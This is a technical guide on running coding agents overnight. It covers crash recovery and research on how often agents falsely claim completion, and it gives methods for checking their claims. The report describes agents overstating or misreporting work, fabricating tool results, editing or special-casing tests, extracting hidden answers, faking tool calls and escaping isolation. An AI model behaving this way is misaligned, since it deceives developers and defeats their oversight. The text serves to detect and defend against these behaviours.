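A crashed run can leave its lock behind and block every later run. *Agent Shell Commands Timeout on Git Operations, Leaving Stale Lock Files*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes the same problem with Git's own lock. An agent's command timed out and left `.git/index.lock` behind, and other Git commands then failed. The launcher should therefore write the run's identifier, process number and start time into the lock. If runs are limited to 90 minutes, a two-hour-old lock is probably a leftover, but the launcher should confirm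 that the process has ended before removing it. On Linux, the `flock` command avoids most of this problem because the operating system releases the lock when the process holding it ends.

A folder on one machine can't stop a run on another, so cloud runs can use the shared repository instead. In an experiment with parallel agents, Anthropic had each agent claim a task by adding a file to a `current_tasks/` folder and sharing it through Git. Git rejects an ordinary push if the branch on the server has commits that the sender doesn't have. So if two runs claim the same task at the same moment, one push succeeds, and the other run has to fetch the new state and choose again.

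This works only if both runs push their claims to the same branch. Claude Code's cloud tasks push to a new branch by default, so both claims would succeed and neither run would detect the other's claim. The job needs one shared branch for claims, and the prompt should forbid force pushes to it.

Lin's team also replaced its locks with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. They found this simpler and more robust than locking, but the agents then tended to avoid difficult tasks. A fixed order of items makes those tasks harder to avoid.

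### Recovering from a crash

The order in which a run saves its work determines what a crash leaves behind. If the run commits the code and then updates the status, a crash between the two steps leaves finished code marked "attempted". The next run repeats a check and loses a few minutes. If the run updates the status first, a crash can leave an item marked as passed when its code was never saved, and later runs skip it.

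| Where the run stops | What the next run finds | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After recording the attempt, before committing the code | "Attempted", with no new commit | Discard partial edits and try again |
| After committing the code, before recording the result | "Attempted", with new code that has no recorded check | Check that commit, then record the pass or undo the edit |
| After recording a pass, before committing the code | "Passed", with the old code | Nothing prompts it to act, so only a retest reveals the error |
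| While writing the state file | A file that programs can't read | Restore the last committed version |
| After both commits, before the push | On a developer's computer, both commits; on a temporary cloud machine, only the attempt it pushed earlier | Push the commits, or do the item again |

The launcher can detect a crash by logging the start and end of each run. If the last start has no matching end, the launcher goes through the table before the agent begins. It has to do this before the new run first executes the test suite, because broken code from the crashed run would otherwise make the suite fail, and the new run would stop and report a fault it could have undone.

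A script can easily avoid leaving a half-written state file by writing the new version to a temporary file on the same disk and then renaming it, which replaces the old file in one step. *Belayer* (2026), a system for restoring agents after failures in training, applies the same principle more widely and treats a saved state as usable only once every part is complete.

Git can undo changes to files, but not an email, a payment or a change to a live database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to check what has already reached outside services. After a crash, it may be unclear whether the run's last request went through. *Agent libOS* (2026) rules out treating a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action didn't happen. If the run had recorded no intention to act, or certainly hadn't sent the request,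 the next run can safely start over. Otherwise, the outcome is unknown until someone checks the outside service.

Agents often get this wrong even without a crash. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs, mostly in a simulated shopping application, in which an agent's script failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. They estimate that the agent then did harm in 24.6% of such cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action, such as placing an order. In others, it deleted data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. Many of the models were old, and most of the evidence on newer ones comes from one small model.

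A common way to prevent repeated operations is to give each one an identifier, so that the service ignores a second request with the same identifier. In a small trial with one model, this didn't measurably reduce the harm, because the model made up a new identifier when it retried. The launcher should assign the identifiers instead, for example from the item and the step. They should stay the same across attempts, because if they included the attempt number, the service would treat a retry as a new operation and run it again.

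Where possible, operations should be safe to repeat. In the date library job, converting the saved orders is the only step that changes stored data. A script that shifts every date by a week would shift some of them twice if it ran again after a crash. A script that converts only dates in the old format, such as "2020w53d7", can run repeatedly with the same result. If the agent can't tell after a crash which records it has changed, it should mark the item as blocked and leave the data alone until the developer has looked at it.

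## How often an agent's claim of completion is false

When an agent reports that it has finished, the developer needs to know whether the work is correct, whether the agent did what the report describes, and whether the report mentions what the agent left out. The answers to these three questions can differ, and published figures vary widely partly because studies address different questions.

Suppose a nightly run has to review 40 files for date calculations that fail in leap years, and two of the files contain such an error.

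| What the agent did | What it reported | Result correct? | Reported work done? | Gaps disclosed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read all 40 files but overlooked one error | "I read all 40 files and found one error." | No | Yes | No gaps |
| Read 25 files and found both errors | "I read all 40 files and found two errors." | Yes | No | No |
| Read 25 files and found both errors | "I found two errors." | Yes | Yes | No |
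| Read 25 files and found one error | "I read 25 of the 40 files and found one error." | No | Yes | Yes |

The report in the second row is an overclaim, because the action log contradicts it. The report in the third row is true, but most developers would assume from it that the agent had read all 40 files. Tests can show whether the result is correct, but only the action log shows which files the agent opened.

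### False claims in everyday reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* provides the best figure for ordinary work. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft sampled 435 work reports and checked the claims in each against the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or failed to support at least one claim.

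A report counts toward the 37% if it contains at least one bad claim, so a report with one miscounted file counts the same as one that is false throughout. Most reports make several claims. The researchers reached a clear verdict on 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports, or nearly six per report. Of the 162 reports with a bad claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher than 37%, because the researchers could not settle every claim from the records.

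The reports come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. These developers were at the keyboard, and they interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in another 45.7%. Some of those objections probably removed errors before the final report, and nobody is there to object during an overnight run. But an overnight task may be simpler and better specified than a long conversation, so the figure for unattended runs could be higher or lower.

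The researchers used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They took the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had collected and kept claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. They could classify 339 of these claims, some of which fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
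| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raises a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and tells the user to refresh to see everything. The page still asks for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent adds four to-do files to the existing six and reports a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent player, although no test has isolated that component. |
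| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports that a fix is already in a pull request, which was merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

These shares, like the figures from Tang and colleagues, depend on what users notice. Users can spot a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation of an old bug, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the claims users dispute.

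In one of the disputed cases, an agent was updating a pull request from a contributor's fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the fork. It pushed the commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to that commit.

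The 225 tests did pass, and the first push did go through. After an overnight run, the developer would have seen a successful exit status, a passing test suite and a new branch. Only the pull request showed that the work was missing.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Agent time includes the agent's responses and commands, but not the user's reading, thinking and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

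### Reviews that leave files unread

Agents' everyday reports mix many kinds of claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) isolates one that a program can check, the claim that the agent read every file it was asked to review. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks with between 100 and 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review. Each task's files fit within the context windows of all eight commercial models, so those models could have read everything.

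The researchers used a lenient standard for reading. A file counted as touched if the agent, or a subagent it had delegated work to, saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. If any file remained untouched, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the report falsely claimed full coverage, didn't mention the gap or admitted it. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times per run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

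In 774 of 1,140 runs across twelve models (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, meaning one that claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The last three columns show percentages of each model's incomplete runs, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
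| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
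| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 usually left out what it hadn't finished rather than explicitly claiming it was done, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look the most honest by far. Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three code reviews.

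Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Reports that mislead by omission are harder to spot. In a release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a module doesn't show the model its contents, and Terra had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported honestly after one proof review, saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the largest group it had not read as the main gap.

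To see whether unread files matter, the researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. Their readers at least knew the review was incomplete. Even runs that touched every file missed nearly a third of the defects, so a true claim of full coverage doesn't make a review reliable.

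Some agents missed defects in files they had opened. When given just one defective proof, a model sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced the standard version instead of checking the text. This error would not be visible in a log of opened files.

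The researchers also tested whether splitting the work among subagents would help, in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. Half the runs required subagents and half prohibited them. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

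Delegation still helped overall, since the percentages work out to about 276 misleading reports without subagents and 183 with them. The higher rate among the remaining incomplete reviews may partly reflect which reviews those were, since Claude Opus 5 had only six left. The main agent may also repeat its subagents' reports without checking them. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic describes this behavior in its documentation for Opus 5.

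### What a claim of full coverage is worth

A developer who reads in a report that a review is complete wants to know how likely that is to be true. The 80.4% figure doesn't measure this, because it describes reports on incomplete reviews.

In OverclaimBench, 409 reports falsely claimed full coverage. The paper doesn't give the number of true claims, but it can't exceed 366, the number of runs that touched every file. At most about 47% of explicit claims were therefore true (366 of 775). This standard is lenient because it requires only one line per file. Only 19.3% of runs, or about 220, surfaced every line that could be traced to a single file. By that stricter standard, at most about 35% of claims were true (220 of 629).

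These figures don't show how often coding agents in general overclaim. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to stress-test thoroughness by spreading evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

The difficulty of the tasks matters because the value of a claim depends on how often agents finish. If every agent that finishes says so, the share of completion claims that are true is

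*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

where *c* is the share of runs that are complete and *f* is the share of incomplete runs that falsely claim completion. In OverclaimBench, *c* is 0.321 and *f* is 0.528, which gives 47%. If the tasks were short enough for agents to finish 95% of them, the same *f* would give 97%. Agents with the same reporting habits can therefore look very reliable on a three-file job and very unreliable on a 240-file review.

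*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' closing messages with the final state of the system in 9,876 recorded customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agents completed 8,146 tasks and failed 1,730. They wrongly claimed success in 616 of the failed tasks, or 36%. If they also claimed success in every task they completed, about 7% of their success claims were false.

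In airline tasks, 45% of failures ended in a false claim of completion, compared with 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check and change the system. That may have discouraged false claims, but Advani tested only one such setting and does not claim to have shown the cause.

Advani also examined coding agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate email, shopping and music apps. When these agents failed a task but recorded a verdict on their own work, the verdict was "success" 75.8% of the time. The models are old, GPT-4o among them, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. False claims were more common on the easiest tasks (88.2% of such failures) than on the hardest (70.1%). Shorter tasks should raise *c*, but this pattern suggests that they don't necessarily lower *f*.

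### Claims of success and admissions of failure

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents from written requirements, then compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. In 40 reports, the agents claimed to have completed the work, and nine of those claims conflicted with the records. In the other 21, the agents admitted partial completion or failure, and none of those admissions conflicted with the records.

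The sample is small, so although none of the 21 admissions was contradicted, the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as about 13%. But if both kinds of report were equally likely to be wrong, there would be less than a 2% chance of all nine errors falling among the completion claims.

In one of the nine reports, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. In another, Qwen3.6 scored 5 out of 100 on each example and, one round later, called its work complete and validated.

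Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the agent's own records contradicted it. Software failure alone was not enough, and the software usually did fail. In the tasks that required building an agent from scratch, it scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on new cases. Most completion claims matched what the agents had done and seen, but they were poor evidence that the product worked.

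A developer can therefore trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success, though admissions can be wrong too. Splicer's agent reported that a version constraint blocked a task when no such constraint existed. A false admission usually does less harm than a false claim of success, because the task stays open and someone will probably look at it again.

### When the task can't succeed

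*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents report when they can't finish the work, whereas the agent in OverclaimBench could have finished it. The study gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, 200 purpose-built tasks with broken tools, missing files or files that did not contain the answer.

In one type of task, the agent had to answer from a file that none of its tools could open. GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of these tasks, the lowest rate of any model tested. Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5%. In other tasks, the agent had to download a document but had no working download tool. Some agents invented the document's contents, saved them in a file under the requested name and continued as if they had downloaded it.

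Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a very different result for clearly reported errors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. When the tool returned an error, the model was honest every time under the main prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. In most of these, the model stated a value the tool had not supplied or repeated the blacked-out one as if it were the answer.

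The two studies seem to conflict, since many of the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study also returned error messages. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can guess an answer to a multiple-choice question about a document it hasn't read, and Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats made unreported failures more common. An account balance is harder to guess, and Sethi and colleagues prompted the model to base its answer on the tool's result.

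The dangerous case for a nightly run is a tool that fails without an error, such as a search that returns nothing because its path is wrong. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. A developer can ask for a similar line for each item in the work report, although the experiment covered only single questions.

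### What the companies measure

AI companies now test for false completion claims themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding traffic.

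*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports a dishonest-summary rate in coding of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests use different tasks and definitions, so both figures can be right. A low rate in a system card is encouraging for the behavior the company tested, but it doesn't predict a low rate in long file reviews.

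Reports from daily use are less encouraging than the test score. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, in which the model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with instructions to assert things it knows are false. This differs from making a false completion claim unprompted, but a prompt that demands a report of success could lead the model to make one.

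### Why agents overstate their work

Smyth and colleagues consider two explanations, both of which begin with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the behavior in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Neither explanation requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

Agents may make false claims because graders reward the appearance of success. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that frontier agents oversell incomplete work and optimize for "apparent success". A grader that sees only the final report can't tell a finished review from a convincing description of one, and it may give a lower score to a report that admits to 15 unread files. Training also often assigns a single score to a whole attempt, so a false sentence in an otherwise good attempt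 gets reinforced along with the rest.

The other possibility is that the training tasks were short enough that the model always did what it reported, so no false claim ever earned a reward. But such training would also never teach the model that the report has to depend on the work. A model that had learned to finish with a confident summary would look the same as one that had learned to report accurately, until it was given a large task, such as one with 240 files.

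The most direct evidence supports the first explanation for at least one model. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Advani found that five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were poor at telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They treated confident closing messages as signs of completion whether or not the agent had succeeded. Training with such a grader would reward confident closing messages, although current models may be better judges.

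There is also evidence that agents respond to what they expect a grader to inspect. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues recount that the research organization METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96. The agents had expected the scorer to read their transcripts. The incident shows that agents sometimes aim at the score itself, but it is far more extreme than an ordinary false report and may have different causes.

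The evidence on task difficulty doesn't show which explanation is right. Both predict more false claims when the work is long or tedious, because claiming completion takes the same effort however much work the task requires. METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, but Advani found more false claims among failures on easy tasks. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. To settle the question, researchers would need training records that show whether false claims earned rewards. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

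OpenAI tried to fix the problems with o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released afterward, falsely claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench and gave misleading reports in 93.6%, a higher rate than any other company's models.

This doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody has compared the same model with and without it. OverclaimBench also tests a different behavior, since its tasks are possible but tedious. A model could learn to admit that it is stuck and still claim to have reviewed every file after reading only some of them.

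The impossible task in a developer's trial runs has the same limit, because an agent that honestly reports that two tests contradict each other may still overstate what it did in a long review. Before scheduling such a review, the developer should run it once, ask the agent to list the files it read, and compare that list with the action log.

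## How to check a claim of completion

Developers can compare a list of files with the action log to see whether an agent opened what it was supposed to review. A claim that a bug is fixed, or that customers can use a new feature, needs other evidence. More than a third of the sampled everyday reports contained a false or unsupported claim, so developers should check routinely rather than only when a report looks odd.

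The table orders the evidence roughly from weak to strong, with examples from the shop's software.

| Evidence | What it establishes | A false claim that survives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's statement | That the agent made the claim | "I read all 40 files", after reading 25 |
| A test result quoted in the report | At most, that a test passed at some point in the run | "All 412 tests pass", when the agent edited the code after testing it |
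| The action log | Which commands ran and what they returned | "I reviewed every file", when the agent saw one line of each |
| Tests that the harness reruns in a clean copy | The delivered code passes the tests delivered with it | "Invoice dates are correct", when the agent changed a test to expect the wrong date |
| Tests the agent could neither see nor edit | The code gives the right results in cases the developer chose | "Customers can pick a delivery day", when the function works but no page uses it |
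| Use of the running product | The feature works in that copy, under the conditions tried | "The shop now shows the right date", when only the test copy has the new code |
| Confirmation at the destination | The checked version is where it should be | "The migration is complete", when no check looked for the old library |

Confirming that a commit arrived at its destination is strong evidence of completion only when combined with the other checks, because the commit could be broken.

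### What the report and the log can establish

The agent writes the test results quoted in its report, and they can be wrong. Among the reports that Wang and colleagues compared with the records, six about newly built agents contained unsupported claims. Four of the six described code as working or verified when that code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, but its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. To check a quoted result, the developer can find the test command in the action log and see whether any edits came after it.

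If a report names the location of a fix, a text search can test the claim. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a check of ten "fixed" claims from a live multi-agent system. A program searched for the named code and the places that call it. Four claims failed, most often because the report gave the wrong location. Ten claims are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the check takes little effort.

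The action log is better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when the log showed they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when it showed they hadn't. If the log shows that an agent never opened a file, its verdict on that file is very unreliable. But a log showing that the agent opened every file doesn't confirm that it read them in full, because in 17.8% of such runs, less than half of the text had reached the model.

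Some log entries are also better evidence than others. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a second log, written by a process that the harness doesn't control, so that comparing the two can reveal entries missing from either. Examiners who received this second log mostly cited the agent's own words from it. An examiner can check whether tests passed from the test program's output, but not from an entry that only records the agent writing "tests pass".

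A checking script also needs a rule for missing evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues make their checker return an error whenever it can't complete a check, because otherwise a missing log would count as a pass. A log that has lost its last entries can still look complete, so they compare it with a separate record of the number of attempts.

### How passing tests mislead

An agent can weaken a test by deleting it, skipping it or changing the expected answer. It can also special-case the test by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer but still fails on other inputs. Even if the agent did nothing improper, the test may be too narrow to show that the work is complete. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent had to add a dropdown menu to a page. It changed one form, the project built without errors,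 and the agent reported that all the changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured weakening and special-casing on repair tasks from real software projects, with the tests changed to contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expected a wrong value, and in the other, two tests expected different results for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were flawed, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

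GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that special-cased them, gave different answers on successive calls, or changed how the program compares two values. On the contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests (over 79% of their cheating), while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. A list of changed test files would therefore reveal most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

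All eight models in that study are now old. More recent evidence comes from METR (2026), which estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

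| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. But accepting every pass made the model look more than 20 times as capable as it did when cheating attempts counted as failures. A developer who checks only whether the tests passed could make a similar mistake.

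*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment built so that the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, for instance by searching the repository's history for the real fix or the computer for hidden tests. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems, as METR had found with cheating in its own tasks. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

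The difference probably comes from the design of the tests. In ordinary tasks, an agent can solve the easy problems honestly, so it has less reason to look for a shortcut. No task in ImpossibleBench has an honest solution, so difficulty mostly affects how much of the project the agent must understand before it can cheat. In a nightly run, a pass therefore deserves more suspicion if the item is very hard or its tests may be wrong.

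Newer models may behave better. OpenAI evaluated whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The evaluation concerned what a model tries to reach, so it doesn't show whether Astra would leave a faulty test alone.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's hands

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

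| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating rate without it | Cheating rate with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, short problems with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, repair tasks with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop | GPT-5, the same repair tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop | o3, the same repair tasks | 49% | 12% |

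The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The stricter prompt already told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but it barely helped GPT-5 on the repair tasks. The option to stop gave agents a specific message to submit, and submitting it ended the run.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code that special-cases the test inputs. A developer can combine the two methods by giving the agent read-only tests to work with and keeping a few others hidden for the final check. Because agents search for hidden tests, the hidden ones must be stored on a different machine and must never have been committed to the repository.

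After the agent exits, the launcher or a CI service can run the final check:

1. Make a fresh clone of the delivered commit.
2. Replace the tests and their settings with the versions from before the run.
3. Run the full suite and confirm that at least 412 tests ran and none were skipped.
4. Run the hidden tests.
5. List everything the agent changed in the tests, their settings and the CI configuration.

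For a Python project on GitHub, one command can produce the list. `START` and `DELIVERED` stand for the commits before and after the run:

```
git diff --name-status START DELIVERED -- tests/ pytest.ini .github/
```

The settings belong in the list because a one-line change to them can exclude half the tests. In the date library job, any output means the item fails. When a job does require new or changed tests, the developer should read those changes before the rest of the code, starting with deleted tests and changed expected values. A new test for a bug should fail on the old code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

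Special-casing doesn't change the test files, so the developer has to look for it in the code. Values copied from a test are a warning sign, but running the code on new inputs is a better check. If the visible test uses an invoice from March 1, a hidden test can use one from February 29.

The agent also shouldn't be able to produce the proof that its work passed. In *Assay* (2026), a system for recording evidence about code changes, CI rejects a change that lacks recent, reviewed evidence. Each record is digitally signed, and in supervised use the agent never sees the signing key.

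Protecting the tests may also change how an agent cheats. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) warns that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are blocked. The limits on files, credentials and network access should therefore be in place before the tests become harder to tamper with.

### Trying the product and confirming where it went

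Tests often replace part of the real system with a stand-in, called a mock. In another case from the study of unfaithful reports, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested its startup with a mock. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. To check whether it worked in OpenCode, someone had to start it there.

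In a third case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The passing health check was for an older commit, and the new version hadn't started. A page on the live service showing the identifier of the running commit would have exposed this. For a pull request, the developer can check that it targets the intended branch and that its latest code commit passed the tests.

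A separate agent can do some of the product testing. Anthropic's March 2026 harness had one agent to plan, one to build and a third to evaluate the result. Like the read-only auditor in LongHorizon-Harness, the evaluator judged work it had not done. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the builder and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed. One stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria for its level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and checked its database. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults.

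At first, the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious uses. Anthropic's engineer read its logs for judgments that differed from the engineer's own and changed the prompt to correct them. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had hardly tested.

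The harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent given the same one-sentence request. The single agent's game looked finished, but its characters didn't respond to the controls, as they did in the harness's version. The harness had a planner as well as an evaluator, and the planner expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the cost or the improvement came from evaluation. It also covers only one program.

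With the next model, Opus 4.6, the engineer moved the evaluation from every stage to the end of the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Models have improved since then, so fewer tasks may now justify an evaluator. A developer can check whether one is still useful by running it on a week of finished work and counting the faults it finds that the ordinary tests missed.

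An evaluator that only reads the work is easier to mislead. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in the records of successful runs on the impossible repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% of the cheating, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent justified the wrong behavior as "backward compatibility" (support for older versions of the software).

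A correct verdict can come with a faulty explanation. In an experiment reported in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded their authorized scope. The developer should also check an evaluator's explanation before copying it into the state file.

### Checking each claim against the log

FaithDetector automates the comparison between a work report and the records behind it. The researchers who collected the unfaithful reports built it with GPT-6 Astra, and it works as follows:

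1. It reads the whole report and picks out the statements that the records could support or contradict.
2. For each one, it looks for relevant actions and results in the conversation and tool records from before the report.
3. It judges whether that evidence covers the whole claim. This includes the claim's scope, such as which files and conditions it covers, and its state, meaning which version of the code it describes.
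4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

For the claim that the live service was "deployed and healthy", a reviewer would find a successful health check in the second step but should reject it as evidence in the third, because it is for an older commit.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with a plain prompt that asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The test used the 2,356 claims that people had already labeled. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. "False" includes claims that the records didn't support.

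| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
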